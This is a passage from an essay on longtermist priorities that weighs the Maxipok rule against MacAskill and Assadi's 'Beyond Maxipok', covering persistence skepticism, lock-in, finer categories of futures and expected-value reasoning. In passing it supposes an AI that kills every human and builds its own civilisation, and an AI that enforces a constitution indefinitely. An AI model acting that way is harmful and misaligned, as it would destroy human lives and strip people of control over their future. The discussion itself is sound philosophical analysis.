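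Another argument for the rule is political. China, Russia and the United States might agree to avoid ending the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. Rivals could achieve more with an imperfect aim they share than with a better one that divides them. This advantage is greatest when the aim is to prevent extinction, and it shrinks once "existential catastrophe" includes political systems that one side considers good and another considers a permanent tyranny.

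A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the essay, objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might make it safer, or it might let less careful developers get ahead. This is a serious practical problem, but it affects Maxipok no more than any other approach that requires estimating the risk.

### Do smaller effects wash out?

Maxipok could be a good rule even if Dichotomy is false. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade eventually, and only an existential catastrophe makes a lasting difference. MacAskill and Assadi call this view "persistence skepticism".

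They reply that it would support a different rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives in some form. If tyrannies always fade, a takeover by a tyrant is no longer an existential catastrophe. An AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not end civilisation of human origin, so this rule would not favour work on AI alignment, which many people who follow Maxipok treat as a top priority.

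They also think lasting effects are reasonably likely, and that a lock-in this century is at least as probable as extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Groups that settle star systems could keep them, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets light years away. Defenders could also put up clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to seize.

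The commenter who had defended convergence through shared information doubted that even an AI with fixed goals would stay the same. New evidence would change its plans and might change what its concepts mean, so "freedom" could come to refer to something its designers never intended. A rational agent may also sometimes act at random, which over a long enough time could give its subjects a chance to escape. These are good reasons to doubt that a lock-in would be perfectly permanent, but they do not show that its effects would disappear. An AI could drift for a million years and still leave the world very different from how it would have been without it.

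Small chances of permanence can matter a great deal. Suppose a policy makes each year 5% better, but half of the remaining effect disappears every century. Its benefits add up to about seven years' worth of value. If the effect instead lasts for a billion years, the benefits add up to 50 million years' worth. Even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long has an expected benefit of 50 years' worth, about seven times that of the fading effect. To dismiss such chances, a sceptic needs either extreme confidence that every effect fades or a principled reason to ignore very small probabilities.

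*Beyond Maxipok* takes a middle position. People can usually make specific plans less than about twenty years ahead, and can seldom predict the effects of their actions more than a thousand years ahead. The exceptions are self-sustaining states, such as existential catastrophe and "good reflective governance", in which society thinks and decides well enough to eventually reach a great future.

This supports trying to reach good governance as well as avoiding catastrophe. On this account, it is too early to choose a particular system, because the world could also settle into thoughtful government with the wrong values. Promoting honesty, cooperation and concern for truth seems safer for now. The essay casts doubt on most other attempts to make permanent changes, since they might prevent later generations from reconsidering.

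### More bins, a scale or no categories

One response to these problems is to use more categories. *Beyond Maxipok* sorts futures into great, fine, "non-futures" with almost no value, bad and hellish. This separates Empty world from a universe of torment, whereas the three-way division puts both in one category. It also suggests that people should focus on making great futures more likely and hellish ones less likely, because fine and bad futures matter little by comparison.

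These five groups are useful only if futures cluster in this way, and the essay presents its distribution as a rough and tentative sketch. If futures are spread evenly, using more bins makes the jump at each boundary smaller but adds boundaries to argue about. With 100 bins, the result is almost a continuous scale.

A continuous scale needs no cut-offs, and it distinguishes a future scored 0.11 from one scored 0.89, which the ambivalent category groups together. But a dull world and a cosmos full of both joy and torment may get the same score, and some people deny that every pair of futures can be placed on one scale. Reporting the amounts of happiness and suffering, who is in control and whether humans survive would show how such futures differ, but would not give a simple ranking.

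People can also make decisions by expected value without sorting outcomes. In Strong World Government, they would compare 99 with 95 and reject the government, whether or not anyone called the loss existential. MacAskill and Assadi still want a way to direct attention, so they suggest working on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. The world government in their example would qualify, since it changes expected value by about 4%.

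The 0.1% threshold is also arbitrary, but it applies to how much a decision matters rather than how bad an outcome is. It covers the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space as well as extinction. Forethought stresses that adding these priorities does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

People's guesses about the far future may be so poor that a crude rule does better than calculating expected value. Suppose a study estimates that a world government would make the future worse by 5 points, but studies of this kind are typically wrong by about 10 points. Suppose such institutions usually change the long-run future by only about 1 point, as often for better as for worse. On standard assumptions about random error, the best estimate of the harm is then 5 × 1² / (1² + 10²), or about 0.05 points. If the government would reliably prevent a 1% risk of extinction,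 worth 1 point, a careful expected-value calculation would recommend the government after all.

In that case the calculation and Maxipok agree because of the belief that institutions seldom make much difference in the long run. People who expect lock-in reject that belief. If institutions typically changed the future by 10 points instead of 1, the best estimate of the harm would be 2.5 points, and the government would again be a mistake.
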